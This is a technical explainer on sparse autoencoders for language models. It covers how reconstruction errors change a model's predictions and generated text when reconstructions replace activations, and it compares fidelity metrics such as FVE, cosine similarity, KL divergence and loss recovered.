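# Measuring how sparse autoencoder reconstruction errors change a language model's generated text

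## What an SAE reconstruction is and what happens when it replaces an activation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to analyze the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model. It turns a vector from inside the language model into a short list of active units, many of which people can name (a famous bridge, a closing parenthesis, legal terms), and then adds those units up to approximate the original vector. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) applied the method to models of up to 410 million parameters, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) applied it to a one-layer transformer. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., May 2024) trained an SAE with 34 million units on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models.

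The list of units accounts for the approximation, which is never exact. It therefore explains the model only to the extent that the model would behave the same way with the approximation in place of the original activation. The obvious test is to make that replacement and see what the model then predicts or writes.

### From tokens to next-token probabilities

A language model represents text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a starting vector for each one. Most current language models are transformers, in which every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. The running vector is called the token's residual stream. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens but not later ones, and then the feed-forward part, or MLP, processes each token separately. An activation is the value of the residual stream for one token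 at one layer. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for experiments, an activation has 768 numbers.

After the last layer, the model converts each token's vector into one score per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The probabilities at the fifth token, for example, are the model's prediction of the sixth. Attention lets each position use information from earlier positions, so changing the activation of one early token can shift the predictions at every later position.

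### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two halves. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), an audit of SAEs in multiple-choice question answering, gives the standard formulas:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, a vector of $d$ numbers, and $z$ is the code, a vector of $m$ numbers, where $m$ is usually much larger than $d$. Each entry of $z$ belongs to one latent, and the function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. The decoder gives each latent a fixed direction in activation space, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the few directions with nonzero $z_i$, each multiplied by its $z_i$, plus a constant offset $b_{\text{dec}}$.

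Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latents' values, weighted by $\lambda$, which penalizes latent activity. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) points out that without this penalty, the network could reproduce its inputs without separating them into anything meaningful. Raising $\lambda$ makes the codes shorter and more readable but the reconstructions worse.

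Unless the designer prevents it, an SAE can easily lower its penalty without becoming sparser. It could halve all its latent values and double the length of all its decoder directions, which would halve the penalty and leave $\hat{x}$ unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of the directions, and Templeton and colleagues do so by multiplying each latent's penalty by the length of its direction.

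Newer designs change $\sigma$. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) uses TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents and zeroes the others, so it needs no sparsity penalty. JumpReLU SAEs, the type in Google's Gemma Scope collection, give each latent its own threshold and zero any value below it.

None of these losses includes the language model's output. They train the SAE to reconstruct $x$ closely, weighting errors in every direction of activation space equally, whether or not later layers use that direction. The latents are also separate from the language model. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes them as entries in a dictionary that researchers fit after the model is trained.

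### Why a sparse code leaves an error

The reconstruction error is what remains after subtraction. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write it as $\epsilon(x)$, so that

$$x = \hat{x} + \epsilon(x)$$

Some reconstruction error follows from geometry. With 64 active latents, an SAE on GPT-2 small can only produce reconstructions in a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional activation space. There are many such subspaces, one for each set of 64 latents, but an activation lies exactly in one of them only if it is a weighted sum of those 64 dictionary directions.

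The L1 penalty adds error even when the dictionary is perfect. Suppose an activation (leaving the offset aside) is exactly $a$ times one latent's direction, and the direction has length 1. If that latent has the value $z$, the loss is $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$. For $a$ above $\lambda/2$, the loss is lowest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, so the reconstruction is too short by $\lambda/2$. Gao and colleagues list avoiding this shrinkage as one of the advantages of TopK.

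Adding latents to an SAE reduces its reconstruction error only up to a point. When Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the error of TopK SAEs on GPT-4 activations, they needed a term, $\exp(-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k)$, that depends on the number of active latents $k$ but not on the total number of latents. If the curve holds beyond the sizes they trained, adding latents at $k = 128$ would never bring the error below about 0.18, where 1 is the error of always guessing the average activation. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, in the extreme case plain noise. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also reports a part of the error that stays constant at fixed sparsity as SAEs grow. Another part is predictable from the activation itself, so the error is not purely random.

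In practice, SAE reconstructions leave out a substantial part of the activation. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues had fewer than 300 latents active per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance, a result they call an "approximate decomposition". Marks and colleagues put the error at 1–15% of the variance for their SAEs on Pythia-70M, a much smaller model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) excludes the single direction that dominates the variance in many models and finds that SAEs with 64 active latents left 12–33% of the remaining variance unexplained. These percentages measure the size of the error but not its effect, since a large error in one direction may barely affect the later layers while a small error in another affects them strongly.

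### Putting the reconstruction into the model

To see the effect, researchers patch the reconstruction into a running model at some layer $L$:

1. Run the original model on a text and record its next-token probabilities.
2. Run it again on the same text up to layer $L$, which yields an activation $x$ for each token.
3. Encode each $x$ into its code $z$, and decode $z$ into $\hat{x}$.
4. Write $\hat{x}$ into the residual stream in place of $x$, dropping the error.
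5. Continue through the remaining layers, whose weights stay as they were, and record the new probabilities.

Papers call this swap patching, substitution or splicing, and Delisle and Tan's "splice cost" is the resulting increase in cross-entropy. *SharedSAE* (2026) and *ScopeSAE* (2026) use the same swap. The runs with and without the swap are identical up to layer $L$, so apart from rounding, any difference in the probabilities comes from the error at that layer and how later layers process it. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) trains some of its baseline SAEs to keep the probabilities from the two runs close, instead of the original and reconstructed activations.

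Most experiments patch one layer at a time. *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* patches each layer of GPT-2 small in a separate run. It also applies an SAE to activations that an earlier SAE has already altered. The second SAE tends to reconstruct these less accurately than clean activations, so good results from patching each layer alone don't guarantee good results when several layers are patched at once.

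The experimenter must also decide which token positions to patch. The simplest choice is to patch all of them, with a few exceptions. *VASAE* (2026) leaves out padding, the filler tokens that bring texts in a batch to equal length. The first position often needs separate treatment because some models produce enormous values there, and the GPT-2 small study drops it from all averages for this reason. Delisle and Tan found that in Llama-3.1-8B, one direction accounts for 97% of the variance when the first position is included and 3% when it is excluded. Excluding it hardly helps in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the figure is still 99.7%.

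The verdict on an SAE can depend on which token positions are patched, so a fidelity score is hard to interpret without a list of them. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on LLaVA-NeXT, a model that takes images and text together, and tested the model on three sets of questions about images. Accuracy fell slightly when reconstructions replaced activations only at the image tokens, but when they replaced activations at all tokens, it fell to near chance and the model no longer gave coherent answers. Rajaram and colleagues think the likely reason is that they had trained the SAEs on image captions, which look little like multiple-choice questions. The image-only test was also gentler because the text positions, including the one from which the model starts its answer, kept their original activations at the patched layer.

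### Fixed text and free-running generation

The procedure above uses existing text, and most published fidelity scores come from this kind of fixed-text evaluation. In normal use, a model picks a token from its predicted probabilities, appends it to the text and predicts again from the longer text, which is called free-running generation. To test a patched model this way, the experimenter has to encode and decode the activation of every new token and decide whether to patch the prompt as well.

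Suppose that in the sentence "The door was locked, so Ana rang the bell," the original model gives "rang" a probability of 0.40 and "left" 0.38 after "Ana", while the patched model gives "rang" 0.38 and "left" 0.40.

On fixed text, the cross-entropy at this position rises from 0.92 to 0.97, an increase too small to notice in an average over thousands of tokens. The evaluator then feeds in "rang" whichever word each model would have chosen, so both models predict "the" and "bell" from the same preceding words. Reconstruction errors at earlier tokens still affect later predictions through attention, but a wrong word choice does not, because the models' choices are never added to the text.

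When each model generates its own text, always taking the most probable token, the original writes "rang the bell". The patched model writes "left", and since "the bell" makes little sense after that, it continues with something like "a note under the mat". From then on the two models are continuing different texts, so comparing them position by position means very little.

Small disagreements add up quickly during generation. If the patched model's first choice differs from the original's at 2% of positions, independently of one another, the chance that a 200-token answer comes out identical is $0.98^{200}$, or about 2%. The changed answers can still be good, since a prompt often has more than one reasonable continuation. But a fixed-text score can be excellent even when nearly every long output has changed, and the score alone doesn't show whether those changes ruin the answers.

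Errors can also compound. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) patches reconstructions into OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot by choosing seven tokens per action, each from 256 possible values. A small error at an early layer can change one of these tokens, which moves the robot to a slightly different position from which it must take its next action. Errors can also grow as a model generates text. The SAEs in the GPT-2 small study were trained on 128-token passages, and their reconstructions deteriorated sharply beyond that length, which a model generating freely will soon reach.

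(The term "output-centric" also has an unrelated use, as in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), where it means describing a single latent by its effect on the model's outputs.)

### Discarding the error or adding it back

Many applications of SAEs change a few latents and keep the reconstruction error instead of running the patched model, so they mostly avoid the damage described in the last few paragraphs.

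Suppose a researcher wants to strengthen one latent. Decoding the edited code $z'$ directly would swap in the edit and the reconstruction error together, and *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), which works on a vision model, rejects that route because the error would blur the effect of the edit. The remedy is to add the error back after decoding:

$$W_{\text{dec}}\,z' + b_{\text{dec}} + \epsilon(x) = x + W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$$

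The two sides are equal because the decoder is linear, so adding the error back is the same as keeping the original activation and adding only the change in the chosen latents. Cunningham and colleagues did this in 2023 when they edited names in a sentence by copying latent values from another sentence. *AlignSAE* (2025) steers a model's answers by adding a multiple of one decoder direction to the original activation, and *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) removes selected latents while holding the rest of the activation fixed. If the edit is zero, the output is exactly the original model's, however poor the SAE, so fluent text from a steered model is not evidence that the reconstruction is good.

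Circuit analysis, which traces how parts of a model combine to produce a behaviour, also keeps the error. Marks and colleagues treat each $\epsilon(x)$ as a node in the circuit alongside the latents, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does the same. This leaves the model's computation unchanged, but some of it runs through error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Marks and colleagues found that removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model's ability to choose the right verb form for a subject, while removing those of the attention and MLP parts did less harm.

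The reason these nodes matter so much is disputed. The LessWrong post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* repeated the grammar experiment on Gemma-2 2B, again found that the residual-stream errors were the important ones, and asked whether they carry intermediate steps of the computation that the SAEs miss. A commenter offered a more mundane explanation, that a reconstruction without its error is an unfamiliar input on which the later layers fail. The researchers found this plausible but pointed to a result it doesn't easily explain. When they carried over only the error nodes from a sentence that calls for the other verb form, the model shifted towards that form, as if the errors contained information about the particular sentence. The commenter agreed that this weakened the mundane explanation, though both explanations may be partly right.

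## Measures taken on the activations themselves

Most SAE papers start by measuring the distance between the reconstruction and the activation. This is easier than measuring the effect on the output, because an evaluator can compute the distance from stored activations without running the later layers.

### The formulas

Take $N$ tokens with activations $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and reconstructions $\hat{x}_1, \dots, \hat{x}_N$. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared distance between the two:

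$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|_2^2$$

Some papers also divide by the number of dimensions, which makes the result 768 times smaller for GPT-2 small. The MSE depends on the scale of the activations too. If one model's activations are twice as long as another's, an equally good SAE has four times the MSE.

To compare layers or models, researchers therefore divide the error by some measure of the activations' size. The normalised mean squared error (NMSE) uses their squared length. The fraction of variance explained (FVE, also written $R^2$) uses their squared distance from the average activation $\bar{x}$:

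$$\text{NMSE} = \frac{\sum_t \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|_2^2}{\sum_t \|x_t\|_2^2} \qquad\qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|_2^2}{\sum_t \|x_t - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than always returning the average activation. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 1 − FVE.

The choice of denominator can greatly change the score. Suppose every activation in a layer is the same long vector, of squared length 10,000, plus some variation with a total variance of 10. An SAE that ignores its input and always returns the average has an NMSE of 10/10,010, or about 0.001, which looks almost perfect, but its FVE is 0. The two measures nearly agree if the experimenter first subtracts the average from every activation, as Deshpande (2026) does in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*. Papers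 also use the name NMSE loosely. For example, the normalised error of Gao and colleagues is 1 for an SAE that always returns the average, so it is really an FVU.

Cosine similarity compares directions instead of distances:

$$\text{cos} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac{x_t \cdot \hat{x}_t}{\|x_t\|\,\|\hat{x}_t\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the reconstruction points the same way as the activation, whatever its length. An SAE that halved every activation would have a cosine similarity of 1 and an NMSE of 0.25, so the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes doesn't show up in this measure. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), a suite of tests for SAEs, also records an L2 ratio, which compares the length of the reconstruction with that of the original. Cosine similarity also gives every token the same weight, whereas tokens with very long activations can dominate the sums in the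 NMSE and the FVE.

The last of the usual numbers, L0, describes the code and not the error. It is the average number of nonzero latents per token:

$$L_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\|z_t\|_0$$

where $\|z_t\|_0$ counts the nonzero entries of the code $z_t$.

### Reconstruction plotted against sparsity

An SAE can nearly always lower its error by activating more latents, so neither the error nor L0 means much alone. Papers therefore plot each SAE as a point, with L0 on the horizontal axis and MSE or FVE on the vertical. Training the same design several times with different values of $\lambda$ or $k$ gives a curve, and one design beats another if its curve shows less error at every L0.

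In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) use this kind of plot to compare a trained SAE with a version they trained further, letting the shape of its activation function $\sigma$ change. On their plots for Pythia-160M, a star marks the original SAE, and a shaded box marks the region where a new one would have less error without using more active latents. When the original used ReLU (which sets negative values to zero), the new SAE reached the same error with about half as many active latents.

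Their results also show that the error depends heavily on L0. Of two TopK SAEs of the same width on Pythia-160M, the one with 640 active latents has less than an eighth of the error of the one with 160. But an activation in this model has only 768 numbers, so a list of 640 latents is not a short description of it.

The plot became standard partly because the MSE is already the first term of the training loss and needs no labels. Nobody has a list of the concepts that a language model uses, and *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the later paper on the test suite, gives this as the reason researchers train SAEs on substitutes such as sparsity and reconstruction.

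Low compute requirements are another reason. Once the activations are on disk, scoring an SAE takes one encoding and one decoding per token. Measuring the effect on next-token predictions also requires running the remaining layers, and measuring the effect on generated text requires the model to produce a long answer token by token for every SAE. Sampled text also varies from run to run even when the model is unchanged, whereas the same SAE on the same activations gives the same MSE every time, apart from rounding. Karvonen and colleagues required that all their metrics be deterministic and that the evaluations take no more than one to two hours per SAE. Those requirements are reasonable for a suite that has to score hundreds of SAEs, but they favour measurements without free-running generation.

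### What researchers report now

The suite has eight evaluations, and most of them concern individual latents rather than the reconstruction as a whole.

| Evaluation | What it tests | Part played by the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered, alongside L0 | how well the model predicts text when reconstructions replace activations | next-token predictions on fixed text |
| Automated interpretability | whether a second language model can describe a latent well enough to predict when it is active | none |
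| Sparse probing | whether one, two or five latents are enough to detect a given concept | none |
| Feature absorption | whether a latent fails on cases that a more specific latent has taken over | none |
| RAVEL | whether an edit can move Paris to Japan while its language stays French | completions after an edit to the latents |
| Unlearning | whether suppressing some latents removes hazardous biology knowledge and little else | multiple-choice answers after the suppression |
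| Spurious correlation removal | whether deleting a few latents rids a classifier of a misleading cue | none |
| Targeted probe perturbation | whether deleting the latents for one class leaves the other classes intact | none |

Only the loss-recovered test runs the model on unedited reconstructions. RAVEL has the model complete prompts, but after edits meant to change the answer. None of the eight tests compares the text the original and patched models generate when each continues from its own output.

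The suite's basic measurements include mean squared error (MSE), fraction of variance explained (FVE) and cosine similarity for the activations. They also include KL divergence and cross-entropy increase for the outputs. KL divergence compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after the reconstructions replace the original activations, and cross-entropy increase is how much the model's prediction loss rises after that replacement.

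Three papers that propose new SAEs in 2026 also report measures on both the activations and the model's output. This is a small sample, but it suggests that authors no longer expect activation error to be enough. Yin and colleagues report MSE, L0 and the share of latents that are ever active, along with the cross-entropy increase and loss recovered. Deshpande reports NMSE and L0, along with KL divergence and the patched model's accuracy on a small language task. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an SAE that decides how many latents to use for each input, and reports NMSE and the change in cross-entropy.

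Measures taken on the activations and measures taken on the model's predictions often show improvements of different sizes. When Yin and colleagues adapted a ReLU SAE for GPT-2 small, the MSE fell by 3.0% and the increase in cross-entropy shrank by 28.9%. With a TopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B, the MSE fell by about 5%, but the increase in cross-entropy stayed at 0.031.

NMSE and the change in cross-entropy sometimes rank SAEs differently. On GPT-2 small, the SAE of Wang and colleagues had the lowest NMSE of six designs at all four dictionary sizes they tried. With 6,144 latents and ordinary web text, its NMSE was 0.038, against 0.050 for a JumpReLU SAE and 0.092 for a Gated SAE (a design that separates the decision to activate a latent from the estimate of its strength). Yet it changed the cross-entropy by 1.52, more than the JumpReLU SAE (1.30) or the Gated SAE (1.42).

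### How an SAE can lose most directions and still score 0.999

Such disagreements are possible because the FVE weights each direction by its variance. Suppose an activation has 101 coordinates. The first has a variance of 10,000, and each of the other hundred has a variance of 0.1, so the total is 10,010. An SAE that reconstructs the first coordinate exactly and replaces all the others with their averages has

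$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{100 \times 0.1}{10{,}010} \approx 0.999$$

The first SAE has lost everything the model stored in a hundred of its 101 coordinates. A second SAE might reproduce those hundred small coordinates perfectly and get the large one roughly right, with a typical error of 10 against a standard deviation of 100. Its squared error would still average 100, ten times that of the first SAE, giving an FVE of 0.990.

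Which of the two does more damage depends on what the later layers use, and the FVE involves no information about them.

Real activations can be nearly this lopsided. Delisle and Tan's figure for Qwen-2.5-7B, where one direction holds 99.7% of the variance, is one case. Another comes from *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log that a single author published in February 2026. It uses the participation ratio, a rough count of the directions over which the variance is spread:

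$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. The ratio is $d$ if all $d$ directions have equal variance and 1 if one direction has all the variance. In the example above it is 1.002. The log gives 1.18 for the middle layer of Pythia-410M, whose activations have 1,024 dimensions.

The log covers TopK SAEs with eight active latents, trained on the middle layers of two Pythia models. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) was higher for Pythia-410M (0.96) than for Pythia-70M (0.81), but swapping in the reconstructions raised the larger model's prediction loss more, by about 77% compared with 66%. The larger model's squared error per token was also nearly four times as large. Its FVE was still higher because FVE divides the error by the variance of the activations, which was 18 times as large.

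The evidence that larger models fare worse under the swap is weak. The study used one training run per setting and only 10 million tokens per SAE, and the confidence intervals for the two losses overlap. When the author retrained the SAEs in a follow-up, with 32 active latents and ten times as much text, the larger model did slightly better on prediction loss too.

Retraining an SAE on the same model gives cleaner evidence against relying on the FVE. When the SAE with eight active latents on Pythia-70M was trained on five times as much text, its FVE rose only from 0.81 to 0.86, but the damage to the prediction loss halved, from 66% to 33%.

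*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* recommends judging SAEs mainly by the prediction loss. For measuring reconstruction, it recommends cosine similarity as more robust than the FVE, because cosine similarity doesn't divide by the variance. Cosine similarity fell from 0.86 in Pythia-70M to 0.81 in Pythia-410M, where the prediction loss was also worse. In Pythia-160M, it was slightly higher than in the 70M model even though the loss was slightly worse. The differences between those two models are small enough to be noise, but cosine similarity, like the FVE, doesn't account for which directions the later layers read.

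### Lower error with the wrong latents

*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that an SAE trained with an incorrect L0 learns incorrect features. According to the paper, when L0 is too low, the SAE leaves out some concepts and also changes what its latents represent. The usual plot shows only a tradeoff between accuracy and a shorter code, so readers may treat the choice of L0 as a matter of preference.

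As a toy example of how this can happen, suppose a model uses two concepts, represented by perpendicular unit vectors. A third of the activations contain only the first concept, a third only the second, and a third both. An SAE with two latents, one pointing exactly along each vector, has identified the concepts correctly.

Now allow it only one active latent per token. It reconstructs the first two kinds of activation perfectly and misses one concept in the third kind, for an average squared error of 1/3. Turn each latent's direction 22.5 degrees towards the other and the error changes as follows:

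$$\tfrac{1}{3}\big(\sin^2 22.5^\circ + \sin^2 22.5^\circ + (1 - \sin 45^\circ)\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{3}(0.146 + 0.146 + 0.293) \approx 0.195$$

Each latent now blends the two concepts, which makes it harder to interpret, but the error is over 40% lower at the same L0, so training on reconstruction would favour the blended latents. If the SAE could use two latents per token, the correct dictionary would have no error, but the blended one still would. It could represent a single concept exactly only by giving one of its latents a negative value, which most SAEs do not allow.

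This is hard to apply to a real model because nobody knows how many concepts a given activation contains, and the number probably differs from token to token. The argument therefore doesn't give a correct L0 to aim for, but it does undermine the plot's underlying assumption that when two SAEs have the same L0, the one with less error is better.

Karvonen and colleagues note that an SAE with unlimited latents could in theory reach perfect reconstruction with an L0 of 1. It could give every activation its own latent, which would explain nothing.

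Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. One design, the Matryoshka SAE, has nested groups of latents of increasing size, each of which must reconstruct the activation by itself. It did slightly worse than the others on the traditional sparsity-fidelity curve but best on five of the eight evaluations, with the clearest advantage among the widest SAEs. They call the curve "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs. They also advise training each design at several sparsities, with L0 between 20 and 200, because many of the other scores also depend heavily on L0.

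### Reconstruction and the joint effect of several latents

People who use SAEs to explain or steer a model usually work with several latents at once. The decoder adds latents together, but the model's later layers are not linear, so removing two latents can have a different effect from the sum of the effects of removing each one. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* measures how reliably such sums predict the combined effect, and whether they are more reliable where the SAE reconstructs well.

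In its main set-up, the study removes random subsets of a prompt's 16 most active latents and measures the language model's behaviour each time, such as how strongly it prefers the right verb form to the wrong one. It then fits an additive model, which predicts the behaviour by summing a fixed effect for each latent. The additivity residual is the share of the variation in behaviour that this sum fails to predict on new subsets.

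Two further measures describe mistakes that someone relying on the sum would make. Sign error is how often the sum predicts a change in the wrong direction. Selection regret is the difference in outcome between the subset that the sum predicts to be best and the subset that is actually best, as a fraction of the range of outcomes.

The researchers compared six SAEs at layer 17 of Gemma-3 1B on three behaviours: copying a name, matching a verb to its subject, and working out which of two people is the indirect object of a sentence. With 1,800 prompt-level observations per behaviour, they found these rank correlations:

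| Behaviour | FVU and sign error | FVU and selection regret | Additivity residual and sign error | Additivity residual and selection regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | −0.080 | 0.011 | 0.269 | 0.220 |
| Subject and verb | −0.114 | 0.005 | 0.430 | 0.235 |
| Indirect object | −0.013 | 0.028 | 0.396 | 0.199 |

The correlations with FVU are all close to zero, and slightly negative for sign error. They would be clearly positive if poor reconstruction made joint effects harder to predict. The additivity residual predicts the two mistakes better, partly because all three describe how badly the same sum fits.

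The experiment always leaves the reconstruction error in the activation, so the near-zero correlations are less surprising than they look. For the same reason, they don't show how much harm fully replacing the activation with its reconstruction would do. They are evidence against using FVE as a general measure of SAE quality, because choosing among these six SAEs by FVE would have revealed almost nothing about how well their latents combine.

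### Weighting the error by what can be read from it

Deshpande's *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* weights reconstruction errors by their effect on linear probes instead of by variance. A probe is a weighted sum of an activation's numbers, fitted to predict some label, such as whether a text is in French. Deshpande compares the predictions of probes fitted to the original activations with those of new probes fitted to the reconstructions. He calls these probes decoders, which gives the method its name, but they are unrelated to the SAE's own decoder.

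Let $X$ be a matrix with one activation per row, $n$ rows in all, and let $y$ be a list of labels for those rows. Ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a probe while keeping its weights small, gives the predictions $K_X\,y$, where

$$K_X = X\,(X^\top X + n\rho I)^{-1}X^\top$$

and $\rho$ sets how strongly large weights are discouraged. The matrix $K_X$ doesn't depend on the labels, so the squared difference between $K_X$ and $K_{\hat{X}}$ measures the disagreement for all possible labels together. Deshpande's training loss adds an estimate of this disagreement to the NMSE.

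Deshpande first analyses the new term in a simplified problem, where the compressor keeps a limited number of directions and drops the rest. Dropping a direction with variance $v$ adds $v$ to the MSE. It adds $\big(v/(v+\rho)\big)^2$, which never exceeds 1, to the new measure. In the example with 101 coordinates, losing the large coordinate adds 10,000 to the MSE, and losing all hundred small ones adds 10. With $\rho = 0.1$, the new measure rises by about 1 for the large coordinate and by 0.25 for each small one, or 25 for the hundred. However, the result depends heavily on $\rho$. With $\rho = 10$, losing all hundred small coordinates adds only about 0.01.

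In this simplified problem, the compressor should still keep the directions with the most variance first, because the loss from dropping a direction still rises with its variance. Deshpande shows that the order can change if the experimenter weights some labels more than others. In a real SAE, allowing only a few latents per token may also change which directions are kept.

He tested the version with no preferred labels on GPT-2 small, training three pairs of SAEs that differed only in the extra term. On new text, the disagreement between probes was 10.6–11.4% lower with the term than without it, while NMSE was equal or very slightly better and L0 was almost the same. The two SAEs in each pair would therefore look almost the same on the usual plot, even though they preserve different information. The SAE trained with the term did clearly better on 67–69% of random sets of labels, the one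 trained without it did clearly better on 9–10%, and the rest showed no clear difference.

Deshpande cautions that these results concern new probes fitted to the reconstructions, whereas the language model's later layers keep their original weights. Applying the same rotation to every activation would leave the predictions of new probes unchanged, so the disagreement would be zero, but the later layers would receive inputs they could not use. He therefore keeps the NMSE in the loss, and he claims no guarantee about how the rest of the model will behave.

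When he patched the reconstructions into GPT-2 small, the new SAEs kept the model's predictions on web text slightly closer to the original than the ordinary SAEs did, with a KL divergence 1–2.6% lower. But on 2,048 prompts that required the model to identify the indirect object, the patched model was 0.9–2.4 percentage points less accurate with the new SAE in all three pairs.

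## Next-token predictions on fixed text

Scoring the patched model's next-token predictions on existing text includes the effects of the later layers, which measures on the activations leave out. Within one SAE design, the two kinds of measurement can agree closely. When Gao and colleagues varied the total number of latents in TopK SAEs but kept the number of active ones fixed, the damage to the predictions closely followed a power law in the MSE. This relation did not hold when they changed the number of active latents in SAEs they had already trained. It also differed between designs, with TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small harming the predictions less than the alternatives at the same MSE. MSE is therefore a fair proxy for output damage only when the SAEs being compared are closely related.

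### The four measures

Let $w_1, \dots, w_{N+1}$ be the tokens of the text. After reading the first $t$ of them, the original model gives each vocabulary entry $v$ a probability $p_t(v)$ of coming next, and the patched model gives it $q_t(v)$. A model's cross-entropy, or loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The cross-entropy increase is the difference between the two models' losses:

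$$\Delta\text{CE} = \text{CE}_q - \text{CE}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log\frac{p_t(w_{t+1})}{q_t(w_{t+1})}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An increase of 0.1 nats means the patched model typically gives the actual next token about 10% less probability.

Loss recovered rescales this increase. It needs a third loss, $\text{CE}_{\text{abl}}$, which the experimenter gets by overwriting the activations with zeros (zero ablation) or with their average (mean ablation):

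$$\text{Loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_q - \text{CE}_p}{\text{CE}_{\text{abl}} - \text{CE}_p}$$

KL divergence compares the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first:

$$\text{Agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_v p_t(v) = \arg\max_v q_t(v)\big]$$

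Cross-entropy increase and loss recovered depend on the actual next token, so they measure how well the patched model predicts the text. KL divergence and top-1 agreement compare the patched model's predictions with the original model's, regardless of which token comes next. These two metrics are more relevant because an SAE is supposed to explain the original model, including its mistakes.

The formulas for $\Delta\text{CE}$ and KL differ only in their weights. KL averages $\log(p_t/q_t)$ over all possible next tokens, weighting each by the original model's probability for it. KL is therefore the expected increase in cross-entropy if the original model had generated the text. People wrote most evaluation texts, and their choices don't follow the model's probabilities exactly, so the two values can differ. Unlike KL, $\Delta\text{CE}$ can be negative.

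The order of the two models in the KL formula also matters. *ScopeSAE* and *SharedSAE* both put the original model first, so the KL increases mainly when the patched model gives too little probability to tokens that are likely under the original. It increases only slightly when the patched model gives too much probability to absurd tokens. Suppose the original gives nearly all the probability to one sensible token and one in a million to a nonsensical token, and the patched model raises the nonsensical token to 2% by lowering the sensible one. The KL is only 0.02, whereas it would be 0.18 with the models swapped. If the patched model sampled its own text with this flaw at every step, it would have a 98% chance of picking a nonsensical token at least once in 200 steps.

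Top-1 agreement has a different weakness, because it ignores the gap between token probabilities. The models can disagree when their predictions are almost identical. For example, if the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the patched model gives them 0.49 and 0.51, the top token changes but the KL is below 0.001. They can also agree despite a large change, such as from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.51 and 0.49, where the KL is 0.62. Agreement is still informative about greedy generation, in which the model always takes its top token, because every disagreement then produces a different token. *ScopeSAE* uses this measure, under the name top-1 preservation rate, to assess the side effects of steering.

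### How a damaged model can recover 91% of the loss

Suppose a model has a loss of 2 nats, the patched model has a loss of 3, and the model with its activations set to zero has a loss of 13. Then

$$\text{Loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{3 - 2}{13 - 2} = \frac{10}{11} \approx 0.91$$

The damage is greater than a score of 91% suggests. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among $e^2 \approx 7$ equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3 nats to choosing among about 20. A language model whose loss rose from 2 to 3 nats would be considered much weaker.

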